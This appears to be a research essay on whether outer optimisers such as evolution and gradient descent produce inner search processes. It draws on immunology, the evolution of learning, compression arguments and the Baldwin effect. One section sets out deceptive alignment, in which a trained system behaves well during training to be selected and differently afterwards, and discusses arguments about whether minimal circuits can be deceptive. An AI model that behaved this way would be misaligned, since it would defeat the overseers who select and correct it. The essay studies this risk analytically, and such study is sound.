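1. B cells, which make antibodies, assemble their antibody genes from randomly combined segments. The body therefore starts with a vast range of antibodies.
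2. After an infection or vaccination, responding B cells multiply in clusters called germinal centres, in tissues such as the lymph nodes. There they mutate their antibody genes at a rate of about one change per 1,000 DNA letters per cell generation. The relevant stretch is about 700 letters long, and Pae and colleagues put the chance that a daughter cell has at least one new mutation at about two-thirds.
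3. The cells move to another part of the germinal centre and compete for help from T cells, a different type of immune cell. Those whose antibodies bind the antigen better tend to get more help.
4. The winners go back, divide and mutate again.

According to *Secondary mechanisms of diversification in the human antibody repertoire*, this mutation rate is about a million times the spontaneous rate in other genes. The cycle is also quick. In one experiment by Pae and colleagues, B cells in untreated mice divided about 3.9 times in three days.

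DeWitt and colleagues measured what the process achieves by running it over and over from the same starting point. They gave mice B cells that all carried one antibody, immunised them, and later sequenced 8,744 cells from 119 germinal centres. Of the single amino-acid changes they tested, 35.6% substantially weakened the antibody's binding or reduced the amount on the cell surface, and only 3.6% substantially improved binding. Even so, typical binding strength had risen about 7-fold by day 15 and 10-fold by day 20, and the median cell was better than the starting antibody in 117 of the 119 germinal centres. In simulations with the same mutations but no selection, binding fell to about a fifth of its original strength by day 20. After 70 days, in a longer-lasting response, some cells had a predicted improvement of more than 10,000-fold. (The predictions come from adding up the effects of single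 changes, which worked well on average but could be wrong for individual antibodies.)

This search is local, so it tends to miss improvements that need several mutations at once. DeWitt and colleagues identified 64 beneficial replacements that needed two or more mutations in the same group of three DNA letters, but only one of them appeared among the best cells from days 15 and 20.

The immune system even has some control over when its search generates new candidates. A successful B cell sometimes multiplies so fast that its descendants take over a germinal centre of 2,000 cells within days, with no selection between divisions. At the usual mutation rate, ten such divisions would leave only about 18 of 1,024 cells (1.8%) with the original version of the antibody's heavy-chain gene. Pae and colleagues found that on average about 32% of cells still had it. The cells largely stop mutating during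 these bursts, so those with good antibodies can multiply without accumulating harmful mutations.

In Demski's terms this is selection, since a failed antibody does the animal little harm. It is less clear whether it is an inner optimiser in Hubinger and colleagues' sense, because, like natural selection, it tests candidates physically and has no explicit representation of its objective. But it is still an example of an outer optimiser producing a second search process where the situations are too varied to prepare for individually. The inner process also uses its own criterion, roughly binding to the antigen and winning T-cell help.

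### When learning beats instinct

Learning is a more familiar way than search to leave work to the product. A product can learn without comparing options internally, so evidence about learning bears only on a broader version of the variety argument, which is that varied situations favour products that adapt after they meet their situation.

Lange and Sprekeler (2020) studied a minimal case in *Learning Not to Learn*, in which an agent lives for T steps and pulls one of two arms at each step. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0. The risky arm's average reward is fixed within a lifetime but varies between lifetimes, following a normal distribution with mean −1 and standard deviation σₚ. Individual rewards from the risky arm also vary randomly around that average. The agent can learn by trying the risky arm a few times and then choosing whichever arm seems better, or it can follow the fixed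 rule of always pulling the safe arm.

The trade-off is easiest to calculate without the random variation, because one pull then reveals the risky arm's average. That pull loses 1 on average, but if the arm's average is positive, the agent can use it for the rest of its life.

- If σₚ is 1, the risky arm is better in about 16% of lifetimes, and knowing which arm is better is worth about 0.083 per step. Learning pays if the agent lives for more than about 13 steps.
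- If σₚ is 0.5, the risky arm is better in only 2.3% of lifetimes, and the knowledge is worth about 0.0042 per step. Learning pays only if the agent lives for more than about 236 steps.

Random variation slows learning and raises these figures. In Lange and Sprekeler's full analysis, a sharp boundary separates conditions in which the best agent explores from those in which it never does. An agent may do better with a fixed rule because the rule is nearly always right, or because finding out when it is wrong would take too long. The second reason limits the variety argument, because situations can differ in important ways and still not favour learning.

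Lange and Sprekeler then used gradient descent to train networks under 400 combinations of conditions, and the networks' behaviour largely matched the theory. Near the boundary, however, the outcome depended partly on chance. When they trained 1,000 networks with different starting weights in conditions where learning was slightly the better strategy, some explored, but others never tried the risky arm. This suggests that gradient descent can settle on fixed behaviour even where learning would do better.

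*A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments* (Kozielska and Weissing, 2024) simulated natural selection instead. Each of 1,000 individuals had a ten-node network that predicted the quality of food from a cue such as colour. Individuals lived for 500 steps and could spend the first part learning before they foraged. When the link between cue and quality changed greatly every generation, networks that could not learn did no better than random choice. If the length of the learning period could evolve, it settled at around 17 steps when the link changed every generation. When the link changed only slightly, once every 100 generations, selection alone could track the change and learning disappeared. Learning evolved less readily in individuals that lived for only 50 steps.

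Experiments on fruit flies support part of this account. In one, described in *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster* (Mery, 2003), flies could lay eggs on an orange jelly or a pineapple jelly. For the first three hours, one jelly contained quinine, which flies avoid. After that, neither did, and the experimenters bred the next generation only from eggs laid between hours six and nine on the jelly that had never contained quinine. The jelly with quinine alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for either one would have been wrong half the time.

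From about the fifteenth generation, the flies clearly avoided the jelly that had contained quinine, though their inborn preferences had not changed. In later tests they learned after 45 minutes of exposure, whereas control flies needed 135 to 225 minutes. They also remembered for at least three hours, while control flies forgot within two. They learned better about apple and tomato jellies too, which their ancestors had never encountered in the experiment. This is some evidence for the model's assumption that an adaptive mechanism can transfer to new situations. But better learning had disadvantages, since the larvae of these flies competed less well than control larvae, and adults that had to learn repeatedly laid fewer eggs.

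In a parallel experiment, reported in *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference in Drosophila* (Mery and Kawecki, 2004), the same jelly was correct in every generation, but learning still improved in populations that had quinine as a cue. This matched the prediction of an earlier model, in which learning is useful until the inborn preference reaches its best value. Variety is therefore not strictly necessary, at least until the preference reaches that value. Both experiments started with flies that could already learn to some extent, so they show how selection improves a learning mechanism, not how one first arises.

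Change can also be too fast for learning to help. In the example with two arms, suppose that σₚ is 1 and the risky arm gets a new average every ten steps. Pulling the arm once to find out its average loses 1 in expectation, and the remaining nine steps gain only about 0.75, so the agent should always pull the safe arm. Lange and Sprekeler did not analyse changes within a lifetime, but they suspect that the interval between changes would have much the same effect as the length of a life.

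Biological theory supports a similar conclusion. *The form of uncertainty affects selection for social learning* explains that when conditions change too quickly, animals that learn from others pick up outdated information. *Developmental plasticity* makes a similar point about long-lived animals. If conditions vary within a generation, early life is a poor guide to adulthood, so selection is unlikely to produce animals that use it to predict adult conditions. In the models of *Choosing Fitness-Enhancing Innovations Can Be Detrimental under Fluctuating Environments*, agents that best judged the immediate results of their actions sometimes even lost to less accurate ones, because they adapted too closely to the current environment and failed to follow its long-term average.

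There is less experimental evidence for this upper limit than for the benefits of learning. Kozielska and Weissing's simulations could not test it because their environments never changed within a lifetime. The closest evidence is in *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009). Dunlap-Lehtilä bred fruit flies for 30 generations, varying both how fixed the best action was and how reliably experience indicated it. The combination determined whether learning evolved. Very rapid change makes experience unreliable, so the result supports the theory indirectly.

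### A slow outer loop with a fast inner loop

When an outer optimiser produces a learner, two processes of improvement run at different speeds. In Lange and Sprekeler's experiment, the outer loop was gradient descent, which adjusted the networks' weights over 30,000 lifetimes. The inner loop ran within a single lifetime of, for example, 100 pulls. The weights did not change during that time, but the network's internal activity carried information from one pull to the next, which was enough to identify the better arm.

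The two loops can play different roles. *How learning can change the course of evolution* describes how, when an environment changes faster than a population can evolve, learning adapts behaviour to current conditions while natural selection makes the learning more efficient. Similarly, Kozielska and Weissing found that once their networks learned well, inborn predictions stayed fairly stable from generation to generation and learning did nearly all of the adjusting.

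The loops also receive different feedback. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares the outer loop to running a business in which the only feedback is whether the company goes bankrupt. That result ultimately matters most, but it gives almost no information about which of a million decisions was at fault. An inner loop can learn much faster from more frequent signals, such as monthly sales or, in an animal, pain. But these signals are only substitutes for the final result and can be misleading. The outer loop corrects misleading signals using only the results of whole lifetimes.

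An inner loop can therefore work well in the conditions it was trained in but badly in others. Lange and Sprekeler trained agents to find rewards in a small maze. Agents with short lifetimes always went to a small reward in a fixed place, while those with longer lifetimes explored for larger rewards whose locations varied. When the agents were given more or less time than in training, their average reward per step fell, and larger differences reduced it further.

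## Whether a preference for short programs favours search

A preference for short programs, like variety in the training situations, could lead an outer optimiser to produce a system that searches. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that a search procedure can be a compact way to store a complicated policy. This would matter even for a system that met only one situation in training.

### The compression argument

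The argument goes as follows:

1. Some tasks can only be done well with a very complex policy.
2. Among policies that perform equally well, outer optimisers tend to favour simpler ones.
3. A search procedure plus an objective can generate a complex policy and still be much shorter than a full description of that policy.
4. For such tasks, an outer optimiser is therefore more likely to arrive at a product that searches.

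Hubinger and colleagues describe a system that receives a map of a long maze and has to output a route. The system could store every turn or a general method for finding routes. Suppose the route passes 10,000 junctions, each with two ways on. A list of turns needs one bit per junction, which makes 10,000 bits. Breadth-first search, a standard path-finding method, explores outwards from the start until it reaches the exit. A programmer can write it in roughly 300 characters, which is 2,400 bits at 8 bits per character. The list is shorter for routes with fewer than 2,400 junctions, but at 10,000 junctions the search program is less than a quarter as long. Breadth-first search also solves every other maze, although training involved only one.

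This estimate leaves out the map because the system gets it as input. If the system had to store the map as well, the path-finder would lose its advantage, since a map of the whole maze takes more bits than one route through it.

The third premise doesn't hold for every task. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a network trained to label random noise probably has nothing to compress. A short general method also need not be a search. If all the maze's walls connect to its outer wall, which contains both the entrance and the exit, someone can get out by keeping one hand on the wall. That rule is probably shorter than breadth-first search, but it doesn't compare routes, so in Demski's terms it is control.

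### Vendrov's objection

Vendrov (2022), in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, mainly disputes the second premise. The usual measure of a program's simplicity is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that does the same thing. This measure ignores how long the program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. Bogosort is probably the shortest sorting program, but it needs about 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten different items, whereas an ordinary method needs at most 45 comparisons.

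Vendrov thinks human programmers' preference for short programs, which are easier to write and check, leads people to overestimate how natural search is. Gradient descent instead adjusts a computation of fixed size, for which Vendrov suggests figures of 50 steps in sequence, 100 million multiplications and additions per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. If predicting and scoring a plan took ten of those steps, the network could do it only five times in a row, though it could consider several plans in parallel. Search would use up computation and memory that could have gone into better heuristics. A search program would also gain little from being short, because the rest of the network is there whether or not the program uses it.

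The limit on sequential steps has become less strict since Vendrov wrote. A language model that writes out its reasoning runs the whole network again for each piece of text, so if one run allows 50 steps, writing 1,000 pieces would allow 50,000. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) cites proofs that this lets such models, in principle, perform any computation. Hubinger and colleagues had already predicted that the ability to store intermediate results would make inner optimisers more likely.

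Vendrov also grants that search needs little or no extra computation in randomised mazes and other tasks with few regularities for heuristics to exploit. In those tasks, a mild preference for simplicity could be enough to favour search. The objection is also compatible with gradient descent producing sophisticated controllers that internally represent the outcomes they steer towards. Vendrov accepts, too, that natural selection favours short descriptions, for reasons to do with the size of the genome.

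### Wentworth's reply

Wentworth replied that Vendrov's picture of search was too narrow. Listing possible actions and scoring each one is indeed very inefficient, but good search methods do little of that. Wentworth made two arguments for expecting training to find such methods.

Heuristics can themselves be general. One way to produce a general heuristic is to drop some of a problem's constraints and solve the easier version. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves the straight-line distance to the exit, which helps in choosing the next passage to explore. The same heuristic works for many starting points and exits. Wentworth thinks heuristics usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal, so a system can store a few and use them for many goals. If so, search and heuristics would complement each other, and search would require far fewer resources than Vendrov assumes.

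The other argument is that problems contain smaller problems of the same type. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, a route-finder can look for a route to Sacramento and then for one from Sacramento to Seattle. One procedure that accepts any start and destination can handle both legs, whereas a procedure built for a single destination would need a separate copy for each. A preference for short programs therefore favours search that can take different goals.

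Some of this disagreement is about what "search" means. Vendrov uses the word for a process that evaluates many candidates, and so would not call human planning very search-like, since a person may consider only a few dozen possibilities directly. Wentworth uses it for any general method that takes in a goal and returns a plan. This definition seems more relevant to safety, because a system that can plan for any goal could competently plan for the wrong one, however few candidates it considered.

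How strongly training favours compactness is disputed. Wentworth argues that a policy that depends on fewer weights leaves more of them free to vary, so more settings of the network produce it. In a network with 100 weights that can each be 0 or 1, a policy that fixes 40 of them has 2⁶⁰ settings and one that fixes 60 has 2⁴⁰, so a random draw is about a million times more likely to hit the first. Vendrov answered a similar argument in the comments with the example of a network that is just a square table of numbers. Some tables have a special structure that allows a shorter description, but almost all lack it, so the pressure towards short descriptions is negligible. The counting argument works only if many settings produce the same behaviour, and how far that holds depends on the network.

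### The genomic bottleneck

Natural selection changes DNA, which guides the growth of the brain, so it cannot adjust the brain's connections one by one. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calls this the genomic bottleneck, because the genome is far too small to list the connections.

The human genome has about 3 billion letters. Each is one of four possible letters and so carries 2 bits, which gives a total of about 6 billion bits. Zador estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons and 10¹⁴ connections. Picking out one neuron among 10¹¹ takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. *Lost in translation* cites a lower estimate of 10¹⁴ bits, at one bit per connection, which is still about 17,000 times the genome's capacity. Both figures probably overstate the gap because, as *Constructive connectomics*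 points out, they treat the brain as an arbitrary set of connections, when real wiring has many regularities. By contrast, a table of all possible links between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* takes about 90,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million, according to Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*.

In large brains, then, the genome has to specify rules for wiring. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that this creates pressure towards compressed policies, and so towards inner optimisers. Gradient descent sets each weight directly and has no equivalent constraint. If that constraint is a large part of why evolution produced planners, the human example is weaker evidence about neural networks. One commenter on Vendrov's essay doubted that the constraint played a large part, arguing that search is so useful to humans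 that selection would have favoured it anyway.

Shuvaev and colleagues tested what such a bottleneck does to artificial networks. They used a small "genomic" network that takes the labels of two neurons in a larger network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. They trained the large network briefly, fitted the small one to its weights, rebuilt the large network from the small one, and repeated the cycle. On handwritten digits, 1,973 numbers were enough to generate a network with 636,010. The generated network classified 94% of digits correctly before any further training, compared with 98% for an ordinary trained network. A network for the video game BeamRider kept nearly all of its performance at about 3,500-fold compression.

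Compression also sometimes helped with new tasks. Simulated cheetahs trained in the usual way often learned to move by tumbling or sliding on their backs. Those built from a genomic network compressed about fivefold ran normally, and they adapted faster when the experimenters raised gravity by 50%. But the network compressed on digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one that started from random weights.

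*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar method to networks with memory. One task was to report whether the last n digits of a string of 0s and 1s contained an odd number of 1s, for every n from 2 up to a maximum N. The network gained a new module each time N rose by one. With 80 neurons per module and N at 40, direct training has to set about 243,000 connections between modules. The number of parameters in the small network that generates these connections barely changed as N grew. In networks with fewer than 60 neurons per module, the generated connections withstood random changes better than directly trained ones.

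These experiments support the idea that a bottleneck leads to simpler and sometimes more general wiring. They are not evidence that it leads to search, which neither paper tested for. If anything, Shuvaev and colleagues' results suggest that it may not, because their networks for digits and video games seem to be compressed sets of fixed responses. A policy can be highly compressible without being generated by search. Zador likewise uses the bottleneck to explain innate behaviour, such as how newly hatched spiders hunt, as well as rapid learning.

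### Penalties on running time

A penalty on running time has the opposite effect to a penalty on length. In the maze example, the stored list takes 10,000 steps to read out. If the maze has a million squares, breadth-first search may have to visit nearly all of them. Suppose the outer optimiser minimises a program's length in bits plus a fixed penalty per step. The path-finder is 7,600 bits shorter but takes up to 990,000 more steps, so in the worst case its total is lower only if the penalty is below about 0.008 bits per step. Above that, working out the route during training and storing it gives the lower total.

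Hubinger and colleagues proposed an extreme version of this idea for Boolean circuits, which are networks of AND, OR and NOT gates. A circuit has no loops, so repeating an operation a million times takes a million copies of its gates. The size of a circuit therefore reflects the amount of work it does. Their conjecture, which they call speculative, is that neither the smallest circuit that solves a problem nor the one with the fewest layers is ever an inner optimiser. The intuition is that a smaller circuit could always compute the answer directly, without searching.

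The researcher Paul Christiano had asked a related question about deception, meaning that a system behaves well in training in order to be selected and then behaves differently afterwards. Such a system has to keep checking whether it is still in training, which takes extra work. One might therefore hope that the smallest circuit would never be deceptive. Hubinger (2019), in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, argues against this:

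1. Suppose that for some set of tasks, the smallest circuit works by searching for a good policy and then running it. The tasks might have the form "classify this image using these training examples", where the fastest method may be to train a model.
2. Suppose that on at least one of these tasks, the policy it finds is deceptive.
3. Combine the tasks into one large task that starts with a random choice among them. Good average performance on the large task is the same thing as good average performance on the set, so the same circuit is the smallest for both.
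4. There is then a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

The reasoning works because a penalty on the time the outer system takes to find a policy does not apply to the time that policy takes to run. The quickest search may therefore not produce the policy that runs fastest.

The conclusion depends on both suppositions, and critics have mostly disputed the first. One commenter asked why the smallest circuit would search when it could contain the right policy for each task, with a few tests to tell the tasks apart. Hubinger's answer is that stored policies take up more room with every added task, while a learning algorithm does not. It would be surprising, for instance, if anything could find the lowest point of an arbitrary bowl-shaped function much faster than gradient descent. The commenter still expected good heuristics to win in most cases. Another pointed out that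 the proof uses no special property of deception, so it shows only that the question for a set of tasks is equivalent to the question for a single task.

The first supposition, that some smallest circuits search, would also directly refute the conjecture about inner optimisers. Neither claim has a proof. The argument does show that a penalty on running time cannot guarantee safety if some tasks are varied enough that search is the solution that takes the least computation.

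### What kind of simplicity trained networks favour

Researchers agree fairly widely that neural networks have a simplicity bias, but they measure simplicity in different ways. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) lists several measures that are not equivalent. For example, networks often learn slowly varying patterns before rapidly varying ones, and ReLU networks (a common type, built from straight-line pieces) typically use far fewer pieces than they could. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites findings that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, typically learn interactions among a few inputs before interactions among many.

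None of these is a measure of program length. A path-finder, for example, is a short program, but adding one wall to a maze can change its entire route, so its output is not a smooth function of the map. A bias towards smooth functions could therefore count against search even where a bias towards short programs would favour it.

Description length predicts some of what networks learn. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as choosing the rule with the shortest combined length of its description and the corrections for its errors. Suppose a crude shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 bits of correction per example, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and needs 0.1. The better rule has the shorter total once there are more than 2,500 examples. On a partly artificial benchmark, Kasetty and colleagues found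 that networks moved from simple to complex features in the order this theory predicts. By the same logic, a search procedure with a long description would need enough data to justify it.

Two theoretical results bear more directly on the choice between length and running time. Jacot (2025), in *Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation*, studies ResNets, in which each layer adds a correction to the output of the one before. Jacot defines a weighted sum of the sizes of the weights and proves that minimising it gives a function with a circuit no larger than the square of the smallest possible size. This measure of simplicity takes running time into account. An extensive search takes many more steps than the length of its program, and Jacot notes that the measure differs most from program length for programs of this kind.

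Musat studies looped networks, which apply the same layers repeatedly, and proves that for very complex functions, the smallest total weight needed to compute a function is proportional to K / log₂K, where K is the length in bits of its shortest program. A function with a K of one million would need roughly 50,000 non-zero weights of the smallest allowed size. Many training procedures include weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights. Vendrov replied in the comments that gradient descent favours functions with a small norm (a measure of overall size), not short descriptions. Musat's result partly undermines this reply, because very complex functions with shorter programs also need less total weight in a looped network.

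However, Musat's theorem describes the best possible set of weights, which gradient descent may not find. Musat also tested whether random weights tend to produce simple programs, as the counting argument requires. The results were partly negative for very large looped networks, although earlier work on networks without loops had been more favourable.

Current language models have features of both cases. A single pass through the network usually uses each layer once, as in Jacot's analysis, but a model that writes out its reasoning applies the same network repeatedly. If the two results carry over to ordinary training, which neither proves, a preference for simplicity would favour search spread over many passes more than search within one.

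## How small improvements can lead to a working optimiser

An outer optimiser that works by small changes may never produce a search procedure, even if one would be the best or simplest result. If a partly built planner is no more useful than none, the usefulness of a complete planner doesn't explain how selection or training built it.

Hubinger and colleagues call this problem **reachability**. A process that makes only local changes can reach a design if a path of small changes leads to it and performance rises, at least approximately, along the way. It may never find an excellent design surrounded by poor ones. Hubinger and colleagues stress the word "approximately" because a search procedure may be useless until most of its parts work. A lot then depends on how well the outer optimiser gets through stretches where performance stays flat or falls.

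In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) tested how much the intermediate stages matter. They used Avida, software in which small programs copy themselves with random errors and compete for processing time. Programs could earn extra time by computing logic functions. The hardest function, EQU, compares two strings of 32 binary digits and marks the positions where they match. The shortest program the experimenters could write for it had 19 instructions.

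EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations when eight simpler functions also earned a reward, but in none of 50 when only EQU did, even though the populations in the second group tried more variants on average (21.5 million compared with 12.2 million). No particular simpler function was essential. In further runs where one or two of them earned no reward, 34% of populations still evolved EQU.

The successful paths sometimes included steps that lowered fitness. In one population that Lenski and colleagues traced in full, EQU appeared at the 111th step from the ancestor. Of those steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The step just before EQU cut fitness by more than half, but when the experimenters reversed that mutation, the program could no longer compute EQU.

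### From feedback to planning

A plausible path to a planner needs stages that are each useful when they appear. One possible sequence is:

1. **Feedback control.** The bacterium *E. coli* already has a signal for better and worse, though its memory lasts only seconds.
2. **Learning by trial and error.** With a longer memory, an animal can repeat actions that were followed by an improvement. The signal that used to steer a single movement now also changes later behaviour.
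3. **Prediction.** An animal that learns what usually follows a sight or an action can respond early, for example by fleeing before a predator arrives. This is useful without any planning.
4. **Planning with a model.** An animal that can predict results can try out actions on its predictions before it tries them in the world. Looking one step ahead already avoids some mistakes, and looking further ahead can develop later.

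Each stage adds something to parts that already work, so selection never has to produce several parts at once that are useless on their own. But the sequence is partly conjecture, and the biological evidence for it is uneven. Feedback control is well documented in living bacteria. *The Evolutionary Origin of Associative Learning* (Pontes, Mobley and colleagues, 2020) points out that there are no fossils to show how learning began, and that learning from associations probably evolved before most of the main animal groups appeared. Some indirect evidence suggests that it grew out of simpler mechanisms. In the sea slug *Aplysia*, it shares many molecules with sensitisation, in which an animal responds more strongly to a repeated stimulus. Fruit fly mutants that can't learn associations also show weaker sensitisation. The evidence for planning is mostly that some living animals, such as scrub-jays,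 seem to do it, which doesn't show how the ability arose.

Pontes and colleagues studied the origin of learning in Avida. Their programs evolved from an ancestor that could only reproduce, and had to follow a winding trail of nutrients. Each nutrient gave a number that signalled whether to go straight on, turn left or turn right. The number for "straight on" never changed, but the numbers for left and right were random for each individual, so no inherited rule could specify which number meant which turn.

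Simple movement evolved first, followed by reflexes. Many populations then evolved a strategy that Pontes and colleagues call error recovery. A program using this strategy always turned the same way at a turn signal, and if this took it off the trail, it stepped back and turned the other way. In two populations, learning evolved as a small addition to this strategy. After its first mistake, the program stored the number it had responded to wrongly and turned correctly from then on. An internal signal of good and bad experiences evolved with the behaviour and provided the reinforcement for learning.

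The earlier stages seem to have been necessary. In three versions of the task, the trail began with a pattern that programs could exploit by reflex, such as a first turn that was always to the right. Across these versions, 54 of 150 populations evolved programs that could finish the trail. In a fourth version, with an unpredictable start, none of 50 populations got past the first turn.

Learning was still uncommon. Of the 54 successful populations, 11 learned, 42 used error recovery and one used a mixture of fixed strategies. Programs that learned scored 97–99% on the task, compared with 78–84% for error recovery, so most populations had evolved the lower-scoring strategy. Pontes and colleagues attribute this to the flexibility of the fixed strategies, which often left learning without a strong advantage, and not to any difficulty in the computation itself. When they swapped the turn signals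 late in the trail, only 18 of 900 populations evolved any ability to relearn them. Ferguson and Ofria (2023), who use the same software to study how earlier mutations make later ones possible, call associative learning a "rare yet evolvable trait". A good set of heuristics can be a useful stage in the development of an inner optimiser, but development can also stop there.

### How learning can guide evolution

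Once some learning exists, it can make other designs easier to reach. *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed this with a deliberately extreme simulation. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, which is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible settings. An organism with 19 correct connections does no better than one with none, so selection can't favour networks that are only partly correct.

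Each connection has its own gene, with one form that sets the connection correctly, one that sets it incorrectly and one that leaves it open to learning. *The revival of the Baldwin Effect* (Fontanari and Santos, 2017) describes a population of 1,000 individuals in which, at the start, a quarter of the genes are correct, a quarter are wrong and half are open. Each individual gets up to 1,000 guesses in its lifetime, and each guess sets all its open connections at random. If a guess produces the right network, the individual keeps those settings and stops guessing.

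An individual with even one wrong gene can never succeed. If it has no wrong genes and Q open ones, each guess has a 1 in 2^Q chance of being right, so its chance of succeeding within 1,000 guesses is

1 − (1 − 1/2^Q)^1000

With ten correct genes and ten open ones, each guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right, and the individual succeeds within 1,000 guesses about 62% of the time. Individuals that succeed earlier have more offspring. Success on guess number g gives a fitness of 1 + 19 × (1 − g/1,000). An individual that never succeeds has a fitness of 1, and one born with all 20 genes correct has a fitness of 20. The table gives the average fitness of individuals with no wrong genes.

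| Correct genes | Open genes | Chance of success in a lifetime | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0.1% | 1.01 |
| 5 | 15 | 3% | 1.3 |
| 10 | 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 15 | 5 | almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 19 | 1 | almost 100% | 19.96 |
| 20 | 0 | correct from birth | 20 |

Without learning, every individual would have a fitness of 1 unless all 20 of its genes were correct. With learning, fitness rises gradually, because each additional correct gene makes success quicker and more likely. Houghton, in a commentary on the simulation, describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless. Selection can also act from the start, because about three of the first 1,000 individuals have no wrong genes. A typical one of these has about 13 open genes and an 11% chance of success.

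This is an example of the **Baldwin effect**, named after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed in 1896 that learning could influence evolution. Offspring inherit their parents' genes, including the open ones, but not the settings their parents learned. In Hinton and Nowlan's runs, populations with learning found the right network after producing far fewer than 2²⁰ organisms, while populations without learning never found it.

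Fontanari and Santos argue that the original simulation didn't demonstrate the full Baldwin effect, in which a learned trait becomes innate. It showed that selection favours learning and removes wrong genes, but many open genes remained. The table suggests they remained because selection against them was weak, since moving from five open genes to none raises average fitness only from 19.4 to 20. Hinton and Nowlan had noticed this weak pressure themselves.

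To test for the full effect of learning, Fontanari and Santos ran the simulation until every individual was genetically identical. All 20 correct genes took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimate that without learning this would happen in about one run in ten million. Learning therefore has a very large effect in this model, but the effect depends on the starting conditions. If open genes are rare at the start and correct genes are common, learning makes the correct design less likely to take over. Learning that is too easy also hides the difference between good genes and merely adequate ones. For 20 genes, by their formula, the best limit is about 256 guesses, well below the 1,000 in the original.

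Other criticisms concern realism. Keesing and Stork note in *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks* (1990) that Hinton and Nowlan used random guessing, not learning in the usual sense. Hinton and Nowlan argue that a better learning method would only strengthen the effect. They also acknowledge that the organism must be able to recognise success, so this ability has to evolve before the effect can begin. If natural landscapes already have gentle slopes, biologists have little need of the Baldwin effect. Fontanari and Santos think nature is unlikely to contain structures that have no value until they are complete.

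The simulation also can't explain where inner optimisers come from, because it starts with genes that already allow learning. When the full Baldwin effect occurs, every connection is fixed at birth, so the organism no longer searches. The variety argument would predict fixed responses here, because the right answer never changes. A simple inner search might therefore help selection reach a complicated design and then disappear from it.

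### Evolving networks that learn quickly

A more recent experiment replaces the random guesses with gradient descent. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, evolved the initial weights of networks that then learned. Each network in a generation trained briefly on a task, and the three that scored best afterwards became the parents of the next generation. Their offspring inherited the weights the parents had before training, with random noise added, so nothing a parent had learned was passed on directly.

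In one task, networks had to match items with their attributes, for example that a canary can fly. Networks trained for 100 rounds in each generation, and their error stayed flat or rose over 4,000 generations. But when Midler and Vazquez trained the evolved networks for longer, the networks reached the target in 148 rounds, compared with about 1,597 for networks that had not evolved. Ordinary networks learned to distinguish plants from animals before they distinguished birds from fish, whereas the evolved networks learned the distinctions at all levels at once.

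If each generation had 100 networks, as in the paper's comparison runs without learning, evolution used about 40 million rounds of training to find a saving of about 1,450 rounds for each later network. That could be worthwhile for a species with a very large number of descendants, but not for someone who only wants to train one network.

The journal eLife, which published the paper with its reviews, called the investigation "useful" and its evidence "incomplete". The reviewers had several reservations:

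- Each network inherited all its initial weights, which is implausible as a model of biology. (The genomic bottleneck rules it out for large brains.)
- The paper lacked a control in which networks repeatedly trained a little and received noise without any selection, so it is unclear how much selection contributed.
- Evolution acted on one task at a time, although brains evolved to handle many.
- The method closely resembles earlier ones, including MAML, which uses gradient descent to find initial weights that learn quickly, and a version of MAML with an evolutionary outer loop.
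- The results may depend heavily on the settings. Networks failed with 100 rounds of training per generation, yet the final ones needed only 148 to succeed.

One reviewer suggested that evolution had merely pushed the networks' representations of the items apart, which made the later task easier. If so, the networks had not become better learners in general. The study is some evidence that selection can improve a starting point for learning, even when performance before learning doesn't improve. It isn't evidence that selection can build a learner from nothing, because the experimenters supplied the learning algorithm.

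### How selection and gradient descent differ

Gradient descent would also fail on Hinton and Nowlan's problem without learning, because the slope is zero almost everywhere if every setting but one performs equally badly. Both outer optimisers, evolution and gradient descent, need intermediate designs that vary in performance, but they use these designs differently.

Gradient descent adjusts all the weights in each step, which helps when parts depend on each other. Suppose a network has one part that proposes plans, with strength a, and another that scores them, with strength b. Its output is a × b, and the correct output is 1. If both strengths start at 0.1, the squared error is about 0.980. Raising one of them to 0.2 reduces the error to 0.960, while raising both reduces it to 0.922, which is about three times the improvement. If both started at exactly 0, the slope of the error would be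 zero for each, and neither would change. But training normally starts from small random weights, so weak versions of many possible parts may be present from the beginning.

Gradient descent can build parts that depend on each other, but this works less well as the number of parts grows. The slope for each part has to be large enough to stand out from the noise in training. If the output were the product of ten parts, each at 0.1, that slope would be only about two billionths.

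Selection can also make progress where small improvements to a single design fail. A population contains many designs, so one lineage can improve while another is stuck. Hinton and Nowlan cite earlier work suggesting that genetic search is good at gathering evidence from widely separated designs, that hill-climbing is good at local improvement, and that the two often work best together. A single mutation can also make a large change. In Lenski and colleagues' experiment, the mutations that completed EQU included deletions and a small duplication.

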